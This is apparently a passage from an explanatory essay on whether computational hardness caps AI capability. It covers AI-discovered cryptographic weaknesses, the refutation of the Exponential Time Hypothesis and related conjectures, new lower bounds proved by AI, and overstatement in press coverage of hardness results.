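Pimpale (2026) argued in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. But the mathematics was weaker than the people relying on it had thought. The day before the disclosure, Goldwasser (2026) wrote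 in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a system must rest on its ability to withstand scrutiny, and concluded that cryptography is not crumbling and that AI can help to strengthen it. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Researchers can also make partial progress against a cipher without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a version of the cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affects any system in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, discusses a later quantum attack on some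 structured lattices. Its running time grows much more slowly than earlier attacks' running times, but it would need vastly more computation than those attacks to break the current standards. Researchers can build on such results even though eavesdroppers can't use them. People can therefore gradually find better attacks on a cipher even when a nearly correct key is no more useful than a wrong one.

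### Missing information

People also cite chaotic systems such as the weather as things AI may never predict, but the main obstacle there is often a lack of information. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days, thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 5 degrees. The error has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 11 days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast to about 31 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 20 more.

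This resembles 3-SAT, where a thousandfold increase in computing adds 26 variables, but the cause is different. A 3-SAT instance contains everything needed to work out the answer, so unlimited computing would solve it. A forecaster with unlimited computing and a perfect model of the atmosphere would still start from imperfect measurements. Encryption has both kinds of limit. An RSA public key determines the private key, so only the difficulty of the computation protects the message. If the key is instead random, as long as the message and used only once, every message of that length is equally compatible with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of computing helps.

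Better measurements may not keep extending weather forecasts, either. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each halving of the initial error might then extend the forecast by less than the halving before, so that the total never passes a few weeks. That would be a true ceiling for any forecaster, like Walsh's example of gains that halve with every generation, but it is unrelated to NP-hardness.

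A chaotic system may still be controllable. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will be in a minute, but only has to predict the next fraction of a second and correct the tilt. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped people would one day control the weather where they couldn't predict it. Nobody has come close, because the atmosphere is much harder to move than a broom. But a limit on prediction limits what an agent can achieve only if the agent can't act on the system.

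### When hardness binds

A hardness result limits what an AI system can achieve at a task if typical instances are hard, a nearly correct answer is useless, and nobody can change the task. The instances must also be large enough for growth rates to matter, unlike the 10-variable puzzles given to language models.

| Task | Typical instances hard? | Near miss worthless? | Task fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
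| Planning a delivery route | Usually not | No | No, the company can move a delivery to another day |
| Solving a random 3-SAT instance near the threshold with 10,000 variables | Apparently | Yes, if every condition must be met | Yes |
| Finding the key to a well-designed cipher from encrypted messages | Yes, if the cipher's assumptions hold | Yes | Yes |
| Finding out what someone wrote in an encrypted message | Yes, for an attack on the cipher | No, the gist may be enough | No, a spy can bug the keyboard |
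| Beating a person at Go | Only if it takes perfect play | No | Yes |
| Designing a better AI system | Unknown | No | No, engineers can change the design, the data or the goal |

Only random 3-SAT and finding a cryptographic key meet all three conditions, and in both cases someone chose the instances to have no exploitable structure. Delivery companies and AI engineers have no reason to do that. Computational hardness is therefore most likely to limit an AI system when an opponent, such as a cryptographer, can choose the problem.

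## How far the underlying assumptions can be trusted

A well-designed cipher limits an AI system only if the assumption behind the cipher is true, and nearly every hardness result in this debate depends on some unproved assumption. In October 2026 AI systems removed some supposed limits by refuting three assumptions that complexity theorists had relied on for decades. In November they made other limits certain by proving lower bounds that theorists had sought since the 1960s and 1970s.

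### What the confidence rested on

A single fast algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, but showing that it is hard requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have hardly ever managed this for problems in NP, so they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and use reductions to work out which other problems must be hard if those are.

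Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, has polled theorists three times about P versus NP. The share who believed that P ≠ NP was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on his own reasons for believing it. One was that many people had looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. He found it more persuasive that such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP. Because of Cook and Levin's theorem, people in many fields who were looking for fast ways to solve their own NP-complete problems had all been testing the same conjecture.

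In the same notes, Gasarch endorsed three more specific conjectures. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The other two concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, which computers can already solve in polynomial time. They held that the standard running times, n² and n³ respectively, were essentially the best possible. Theorists had found 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each, but far more problems were known to be NP-complete, and Gasarch regretted that nothing like Cook and Levin's theorem supported the conjectures.

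Some of the confidence in these assumptions came from the limits of known methods. In k-SAT, each condition mentions up to k variables. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) reports that every known approach to k-SAT with n variables took about 2 to the power n(1 − c/k) steps, where c is a constant, so the saving over exhaustive search shrank as conditions got longer. Some researchers hypothesised from this that no algorithm, including those not yet discovered, could do fundamentally better.

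### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It allowed for algorithms faster than 1.307ⁿ, perhaps 1.2ⁿ or 1.01ⁿ, but ruled out bases arbitrarily close to 1. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output (about 14,000 pages).

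Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

multiplied by a polynomial. The algorithm works for k-SAT with any fixed k, and it counts the solutions as well as deciding whether there are any. It therefore also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the best running time for k-SAT gets closer and closer to 2ⁿ as k grows.

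The O hides a constant. If we set the constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the formula gives the following exponents:

| Number of variables, n | Exponent in the new bound |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶, or 65,536 | n, the same as trying every assignment |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75n |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50n |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31n |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 0.19n |

The fraction in front of n falls towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. The 1.307ⁿ algorithm has an exponent of 0.39n at every size, so on these figures the new algorithm doesn't become faster until about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables.

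The actual algorithms need even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store a larger input. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that by Anthropic's own analysis, its algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Majdoddin's much higher figure, 2 to the power 8.6 billion, is the threshold for beating the better of the older algorithms, not brute force.

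Later versions are simpler but no more useful in practice. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) quotes one by Shiva Kintali that combines four techniques. One of them, sparsification, replaces a formula that has many conditions with a collection of formulas that each have few. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does.

### What the new algorithms leave alone

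The refutation applies to k-SAT and to problems that translate into it without growing much, such as independent set. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, or for subset sum (whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target), which still takes roughly 2 to the power n/2. Translating these problems into 3-SAT uses too many variables. For example, describing a tour of n cities with a variable for each statement of the form "city A comes seventh" takes n² variables, or 400 for 20 cities, before encoding any distances. A small saving on an exponent of 400 still leaves it far above 20, the exponent for the best existing algorithm.

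Even a modest increase in variables can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must be connected to one another. A natural encoding of that requirement takes about n log n variables. The extra factor of log n outweighs the new algorithm's saving, which divides the exponent by less than √log n.

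The new algorithms do not threaten ciphers, for a similar reason. A satisfiability formula for the cipher AES has thousands of variables, so even an algorithm that cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables would take 2 to the power of several hundred steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every 128-bit key. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the new algorithms probably do not make it harder for quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones, and calls the algorithms "unlikely to be practical". The question arises because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum circuit by counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

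### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million triples, but a textbook algorithm needs only about n² steps, or a million. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in an n-point network, which takes about n³ steps with textbook methods. Decades of work had improved on these running times only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

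In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduce the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Claude found the algorithm that refuted both conjectures, and they simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Halving the steps would require a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers for 3SUM, or a network of about 2²⁰⁰⁰ points for shortest paths.

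Both problems reduce to a question about networks. Suppose there are two large groups of people, a small group of intermediaries, and a long list of pairs, each with one person from each large group. The task is to determine, for each pair, whether there is an intermediary both people know. One could check the pairs one at a time, or use fast matrix multiplication to find the answers for all possible pairs at once, but the second approach also computes many unneeded answers. The new algorithm, most of whose ingredients had been in print for over 40 years, takes a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unneeded answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed.

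Many researchers had considered the general version of this network problem one of the most reliably hard in the field, because 3SUM and shortest paths both reduced to it. The equivalences between problems had let many people test a single conjecture. But a reduction also turns a faster algorithm for one problem into a faster algorithm for another, so one new method sped up many problems at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this "a great success for fine-grained complexity", the branch of the theory that studies exact exponents. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* appeared the same month.

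Theorists had also proved lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, a shortest-paths program that can only add distances and pick the smaller of two needs about n³ steps. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which converts the distances into a counting problem and multiplies matrices of whole numbers. The theorem was therefore misleading as evidence about algorithms in general.

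### Why P ≠ NP is in a better position

Gasarch had believed four conjectures. OpenAI's model proved one of them, the Unique Games Conjecture, in October, but the other three were false. Decades of failed attempts to disprove those three were poor evidence that they were true, so similar failures may also be poor evidence for P ≠ NP.

They are somewhat better, because it would take much more to refute P ≠ NP. An algorithm that saves even a tiny fraction of the exponent refutes a conjecture that the exponent is exactly 2, whereas refuting P ≠ NP takes a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. There is a lot of room between the Exponential Time Hypothesis and P ≠ NP:

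| Claim about the worst case of 3-SAT with n variables | Growth that the claim would still allow | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0 (Exponential Time Hypothesis) | 1.001ⁿ | Refuted |
| No algorithm takes only 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0 (Satisfiability Hypothesis) | 2^(n/log n) | Open |
| It takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c above 0 | 2^(n^0.1) | Open |
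| It takes more than any polynomial (P ≠ NP) | n^(log log log n) | Open |

Each claim in the table implies the ones below it. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990. They measured a problem's difficulty by its *power index*, the smallest α for which algorithms can solve it in about 2^(L^α) steps, where L is the input length. The new algorithms save less than any fixed power of n, so the best known power index for 3-SAT is still 1. A polynomial-time algorithm would lower it to 0.

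Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive under the Satisfiability Hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. For example, the older hypothesis gave a lower bound of about 2^√n on the time needed to solve the round-trip problem in a flat, map-like network. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below one half, such as 0.49. They also list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if this one fails too. Gasarch proposes other replacements, such as a conjecture that 3SUM can't be solved with an exponent below 1.5, though he jokes that it will last until an AI reaches 1.499999.

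But AI weakens the argument from failed attempts. People's failure to find an algorithm is good evidence that none exists only if they would probably have found one, and in October AI systems found several that people had missed. If P = NP had a proof of the same kind, these systems might have found it too, but nobody outside the companies knows how hard they have looked. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% in November.

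### Limits that AI proved

Aaronson raised his estimate because of a new proof about the *permanent* of a matrix. The better-known *determinant* adds and subtracts products of entries, each containing one entry from every row and column. The permanent uses the same products but only adds them. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

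Subtraction makes many terms in the determinant cancel, so one can calculate it for an n × n matrix in about n³ steps. The best known method for the permanent, whose formula has no subtraction, takes about 2ⁿ. In the late 1970s Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved it on 23 November 2026, with proofs verified in Lean.

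Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound, showing that the number of operations grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. If we again ignore the constant and use base 2, a 256 × 256 matrix needs at least 2¹⁶ operations, or 65,536. This is only the number of entries in the matrix, whereas the best known method takes about 2²⁵⁶ operations. For n = 2⁶⁴, the bound is n⁴. The number of operations needed to compute the permanent therefore outgrows every polynomial, but nobody has ruled out that it does so very slowly.

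A day later OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n×n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and researchers kept lowering it after that. Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) records that it stood at 2.37117 in August 2026, after an improvement by Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25 in October. The November proof shows that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for arithmetic circuits, which can only add, subtract, multiply and divide. These circuits need at least (n^2.25)/2 multiplications or divisions.

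Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent for multiplication was 2. Multiplication turned out to be harder than they expected, and 3SUM easier than others had expected. He had not expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The same post describes a new result on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N samples into frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about N log N steps. OpenAI's model reduced this to roughly N√log N and proved that circuits built from linear operations can't do substantially better.

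The new bound applies to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computing in neural networks, but it is far from limiting them. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the textbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while the bound is 500 million. AI chips mostly use the textbook method because the algorithms with the lowest exponents have enormous constant factors.

These lower bounds, like the old theorem about shortest paths, apply only to restricted kinds of program. A general program can inspect and rearrange the individual bits of a number, which an arithmetic circuit can't do. Gasarch notes that no one has yet proved the same limit for circuits that work on bits, though he thinks it probably holds for them too. VP ≠ VNP leaves P versus NP open for a similar reason. Aaronson nonetheless wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

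### What this means for arguments about a ceiling

A proof of P ≠ NP would prove the main assumption behind thousands of hardness results, but it would not show that any of those problems takes an astronomical number of steps at a realistic size. Suppose the best algorithm for 3-SAT took n^(log log log n) steps. This grows faster than every polynomial, because the exponent eventually passes any fixed number. But with logarithms to base 2, the exponent reaches 3 only at n = 2²⁵⁶, so the algorithm would take at most n³ steps on any formula anyone could write down. P ≠ NP doesn't rule out such an algorithm, though hardly any theorist expects one to exist.

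This gap affects part of van Rooij and colleagues' argument. The October refutations don't affect their theorem or their claim that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", which is about the number of errors, not steps. But their claim that scaling up will take an "astronomical" amount of resources, and their later claim that the sun will die out first, both require a lower bound on the number of steps at particular sizes, which the theorem doesn't provide.

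The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be the natural way to fill the gap in the claim about resources, although it would have filled only part of it. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a learning problem of size about s^b. According to Brunner and colleagues, the Satisfiability Hypothesis then rules out algorithms for the new problem that take substantially fewer than 2 to the power N^(1/b) steps, where N is its size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis gave almost the same bound. For a problem of 130,000 bits, about the length of the median session in the psychology data that Oh and Gobet used, the result depends almost entirely on b:

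| b | Steps at N = 130,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10³⁹¹³⁴ |
| 2 | about 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 3 | about 2 × 10¹⁵, or three weeks at a billion steps a second |
| 5 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | about 9 |

A proof of intractability only needs b to be some fixed number, so any of these values would do. To support the word "astronomical", van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that b is small for the whole chain of translations from 3-SAT to AI-by-Learning, and also keep track of the constants. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis therefore removed one possible premise for their claim about resources, but the larger gap, the lack of a bound on b and the constants, was already there. The refutation also doesn't provide a fast learning method, because the reductions run from 3-SAT to learning and not the other way round.

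One could try to get a higher bound from cryptography. If breaking a certain cipher takes exponential time, so does learning to predict its output from examples. But assuming that the cipher is this hard to break is much stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, and so is assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

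## How researchers, press and public have read these results

Most people learn of a hardness result from an abstract, a press release or a headline, and these rarely state the assumptions behind it. Most of the Ingenia Theorem's qualifications had been dropped before any journalist wrote about it.

### From "intractable" to "impossible"

Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* quotes the theorem in full as "AI-by-Learning is intractable". The details are all in the definition of AI-by-Learning, under which a method is a solution only if it works for every distribution.

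From the start, van Rooij and colleagues described their result more broadly than the theorem supports. In August 2023, Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, quoted a sentence from the preprint in which they call "(re)making human-like or human-level minds" computationally intractable. In the published abstract, they write that creating such systems is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that they formally prove it. The theorem covers only learning from data, but neither sentence mentions this, the distributions or the unproved assumption about NP. A psychologist reading the abstract would have no reason to suspect an assumption, though a complexity theorist would guess that there was one.

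At the end of September 2024, Radboud University issued a press release headed *Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable*. Its opening paragraph went further than the headline, calling the idea that AI will surpass the brain "unlikely to ever come to fruition". A few lines later, in the nearly verbatim copy on ScienceBlog, van Rooij says that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible" and that chasing it is "a fool's errand". In a later quotation, van Rooij adds that AGI may be possible in principle but that "principle isn't enough to make it actually doable", so "impossible" here means impossible in practice.

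Computable, a Dutch IT publication, carried the release's quotations almost word for word. Van Rooij gives the example of someone in a conversation remembering a remark from fifteen minutes or a year ago, or something they learned half a lifetime ago. Guest adds that there will never be enough computing power to do the same with machine learning, because we would run out of natural resources long before we came close.

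The hard part of the example is knowing which old remark matters now, which is presumably what van Rooij had in mind. Storing the remarks is much easier. Someone who hears and speaks 30,000 words a day for 40 years gets through about 440 million words, which take up less than 3 gigabytes as text. However, the proof does not deal with memory or relevance, and it gives no number of steps to compare with the world's resources.

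Each change of wording needs a premise that the previous wording did not:

| Where | Claim | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No efficient method works for every distribution | Some problem in NP is outside BPP |
| Abstract | Creating human-like cognition is intractable | Human behaviour is among the hard distributions, and learning from data is the only way to create it |
| Press release, van Rooij | AGI is impossible in practice | Nobody will get there with a slow method or a lucky one |
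| Press release, Guest | Natural resources would run out first | A very large lower bound on the number of steps at human-level sizes |
| The 2026 article for psychologists | The sun will die out first | The same, plus a forecast of future computing power |

The researchers chose the strongest words themselves, and news sites mostly passed them on.

### What readers made of the release

On 30 September 2024, De Martin forwarded the release to an Italian mailing list (*Don't believe the hype*, 2024). Someone replied with a link to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, and described it as along the same lines. The conclusions are similar, but the premises are nearly opposite. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human mind is too complex to model on a computer, whereas van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation and that a suitable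 program exists.

In one online discussion, a reader wrote that AGI is inevitable unless brains do something silicon can't or we destroy ourselves first. The theorem is about a third possibility, that a program for AGI exists but nobody can find it.

Another reader, unprompted, raised a good objection: "This isn't a proof that AI is impossible". The reader wrote that it shows only that developing AI will take more than learning from training data, a qualification the abstract had dropped. The reader also thought that solving NP-hard problems of this size would take more resources than the universe has, which goes further than Guest's reference to natural resources. A more serious problem, harder to spot without reading the proof, is that it covers arbitrary distributions and not the human one. Guerzhoy raised that objection in a paper in November 2024, less than two months after the release.

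### Agents "mathematically doomed to fail"

Sikka and Sikka's paper attracted little notice in 2025. It reached a much larger audience in January 2026, when Wired published *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*. The article opens with the question of when AI agents will run our lives and suggests an answer borrowed from a *New Yorker* cartoon, "How about never?" The subheading says that a research paper suggests agents are "mathematically doomed to fail", and that the industry disagrees.

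The article says only that the paper "purports" to show this. But the line under the headline presents the dispute as mathematics against industry, which implies that only people with something to sell disagree. The best objections to the paper are also mathematical, such as Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a model with enough room to write out its working can solve any tractable problem. And Vishal Sikka, who co-wrote the paper, works in the industry himself. He used to run the IT company Infosys and now heads Vianai, an AI services startup.

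Sikka told the magazine that there is "no way [agents] can be reliable". This too goes beyond the theorem, because an agent's reliability also depends on how often its tasks need more computation than its model does on the prompt.

### Headlines about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis got more dramatic headlines and, on the whole, better articles. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) announced in its headline that the sky had fallen on computing, but the article correctly explains that P = NP does not follow. Its main example is more misleading than the headline. The article says that filling in a sudoku with 100 blanks by exhaustive search would take all the world's computers until after the sun had cooled, and a reader could easily conclude that the new algorithms have brought such puzzles within reach. The algorithms are no help at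 that size, and ordinary solvers already finish most sudokus in a moment.

In the China Science Daily article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 许 (2026) called the refutation an important step towards settling P versus NP, but it is hard to say in which direction. A proof of the hypothesis would have implied P ≠ NP, so the refutation rules out one way of proving that. The new algorithms are also far from polynomial time, so they do little to show that P = NP.

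The same article explains well how people checked the result. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. The company neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication. Anthropic's own refutation appeared on a repository called Hexagon with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

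Other outlets corrected the likely misunderstandings within days. Popular AI (2026) explained in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the hypothesis was a conjecture, not a fundamental law, and that refuting it does not by itself defeat encryption or make scheduling easy. Alkan (2026) answered "No" in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* to the question of whether the result would make computers faster.

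Alkan cites an estimate that the advantage over exhaustive search begins only beyond about 10²³⁸⁹ variables. The bound checked in Lean gives the same number if its hidden constant is set to 1 and its logarithms are natural. The actual algorithms need even larger inputs. If anything, Alkan was too cautious about the proofs. Both had passed Lean's checks, and between 2 and 5 November outside researchers had closed a remaining gap by formalising the step to a standard model of a computer.

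In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026) told Axios readers in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that if AI solves P versus NP, everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk. A solution would threaten most encryption only if it proved that P = NP, rather than P ≠ NP, and came with an algorithm fast enough to run. A week later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were withholding methods for attacking some cryptography, so the rumour of unpublished secrets had some basis, but P versus NP was still open.

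### Vardi and Fortnow in 2016

Complexity theorists had argued about this kind of coverage ten years earlier. In November 2015 news broke that László Babai had found a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, complained in an editor's letter about reports that the algorithm solved the problem "efficiently". Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows slowly with n. A running time of n^(log n), for example, comes to about 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000, nearly as many as trying every possible guest list drawn from 100 people.

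Vardi's other example was a headline about computer scientists spending 40 years looking for a solution that doesn't exist. They had wanted a faster way to calculate *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. Textbook methods take about n² steps. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had proved that no method can be substantially faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, but the headline left out that condition. Vardi thought that once people are used to one unproved assumption, they find it easier to make a stronger one, and he called this a moral hazard. The only evidence for the strong hypothesis was that nobody had found a good enough algorithm, and he thought new algorithms were more likely than new lower bounds.

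Fortnow (2016), in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, replied that the field can't yet prove strong lower bounds, so it has to work from assumptions. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. He also defended the journalists. A science writer had once told him that scientists want every article to be fully correct, but that he wrote for readers who want to be excited by science. Fortnow thought "we all win" if inaccurate stories get the public interested in the theory of computing.

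Some of Fortnow's readers disagreed. One wrote that the stories were more than a little inaccurate, because the public wants fast programs and would be disappointed when complexity theory didn't supply them. A second agreed that bad coverage does harm, and worried about a "Theory Winter" like the slumps that followed earlier overselling of AI. But this commenter had found that people outside science are fascinated by how reductions connect so many different problems. If so, accurate stories would lose less public interest than Fortnow's friend supposed, since the connections are true and need no exaggeration. A third pointed to physics, whose popular writers had just got gravitational waves into the headlines without promising a useful application.

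Lipton (2016), in *Waves, Hazards, and Guesses*, also drew on physics, but to defend the assumptions. Although physics is an empirical science, guesses still shape how physicists organise their theories and which large experiments get funded.

Vardi's complaint has held up better than the headline. The strong hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. That removed the reason for saying that no faster method for edit distance exists, although the refutation doesn't supply one. Another assumption on Fortnow's list, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. Working from assumptions was therefore reasonable, and the mistake was leaving them out. Fortnow also wrote that scientists rarely mislead the press, but with the Ingenia Theorem, the word "impossible" came from a scientist.

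### What specialists do with a hardness result

Fortnow reads the cartoon in Garey and Johnson's book as advice to give up on NP-complete problems, but the book has a chapter on coping with them. In 2025 he advised treating NP-completeness as a starting point, which is closer to that chapter than to his reading of the cartoon.

In the same post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes a limit that, by contrast, has come to matter more in practice. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for working out what programs compute, but this used to matter little because people designed most programs and knew how they were supposed to work. Nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network in that sense, so, he writes, we can mostly only look at its inputs and outputs, just as with an arbitrary program.

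Vardi (2010) called for a complexity theory that would explain "both the difficulty and the easiness of problems like SAT", since the existing theory explained mainly the difficulty. Aaronson criticises people who present the limits of worst-case analysis as a discovery, comparing them to someone who dismisses physics because it uses frictionless surfaces. Complexity theorists know that real instances may be easy, just as physicists know that real surfaces have friction. That is a fair defence of the theorists, but it doesn't help a reader who has seen only an abstract that leaves out the idealisation.

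Van Rooij and colleagues use hardness to argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. This seems at odds with van Rooij's rule in cognitive science that a theory needs revision if it describes people as solving an intractable problem. Children do learn the behaviour of the people around them, so by the same rule the intractability of AI-by-Learning would be a reason to revise its definition, perhaps by limiting the distributions to ones that resemble human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues instead keep the definition and conclude that engineers will fail.

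### "Not inevitable" and "impossible"

AGI could be neither inevitable nor impossible. Anyone who gives it a 5% or a 60% chance of arriving this century rejects both descriptions.

If some problem in NP is outside BPP, the theorem shows that finding a pattern can be infeasible even with unlimited examples. This rebuts a common argument that machine learning will inevitably learn human behaviour, which assumes that human behaviour is a pattern and that machine learning can find any pattern given enough data. Anyone who expects learning to succeed on human behaviour therefore needs a reason specific to human behaviour, or evidence from systems that already learn it.

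Showing that a task is impossible takes much more than showing that a method sometimes fails. If one patient in a drug trial doesn't recover, the drug doesn't always work, but it may still work for the next patient. Likewise, there are patterns that no efficient method can learn, but that doesn't settle whether human behaviour is one of them.

Whether AGI is impossible or merely not inevitable matters for the release's practical advice. If it is impossible, spending money on it is futile and nobody needs to prepare for it. If it is merely not inevitable, the spending is a gamble, and people who fear AGI have as much reason to prepare as people who hope for it.
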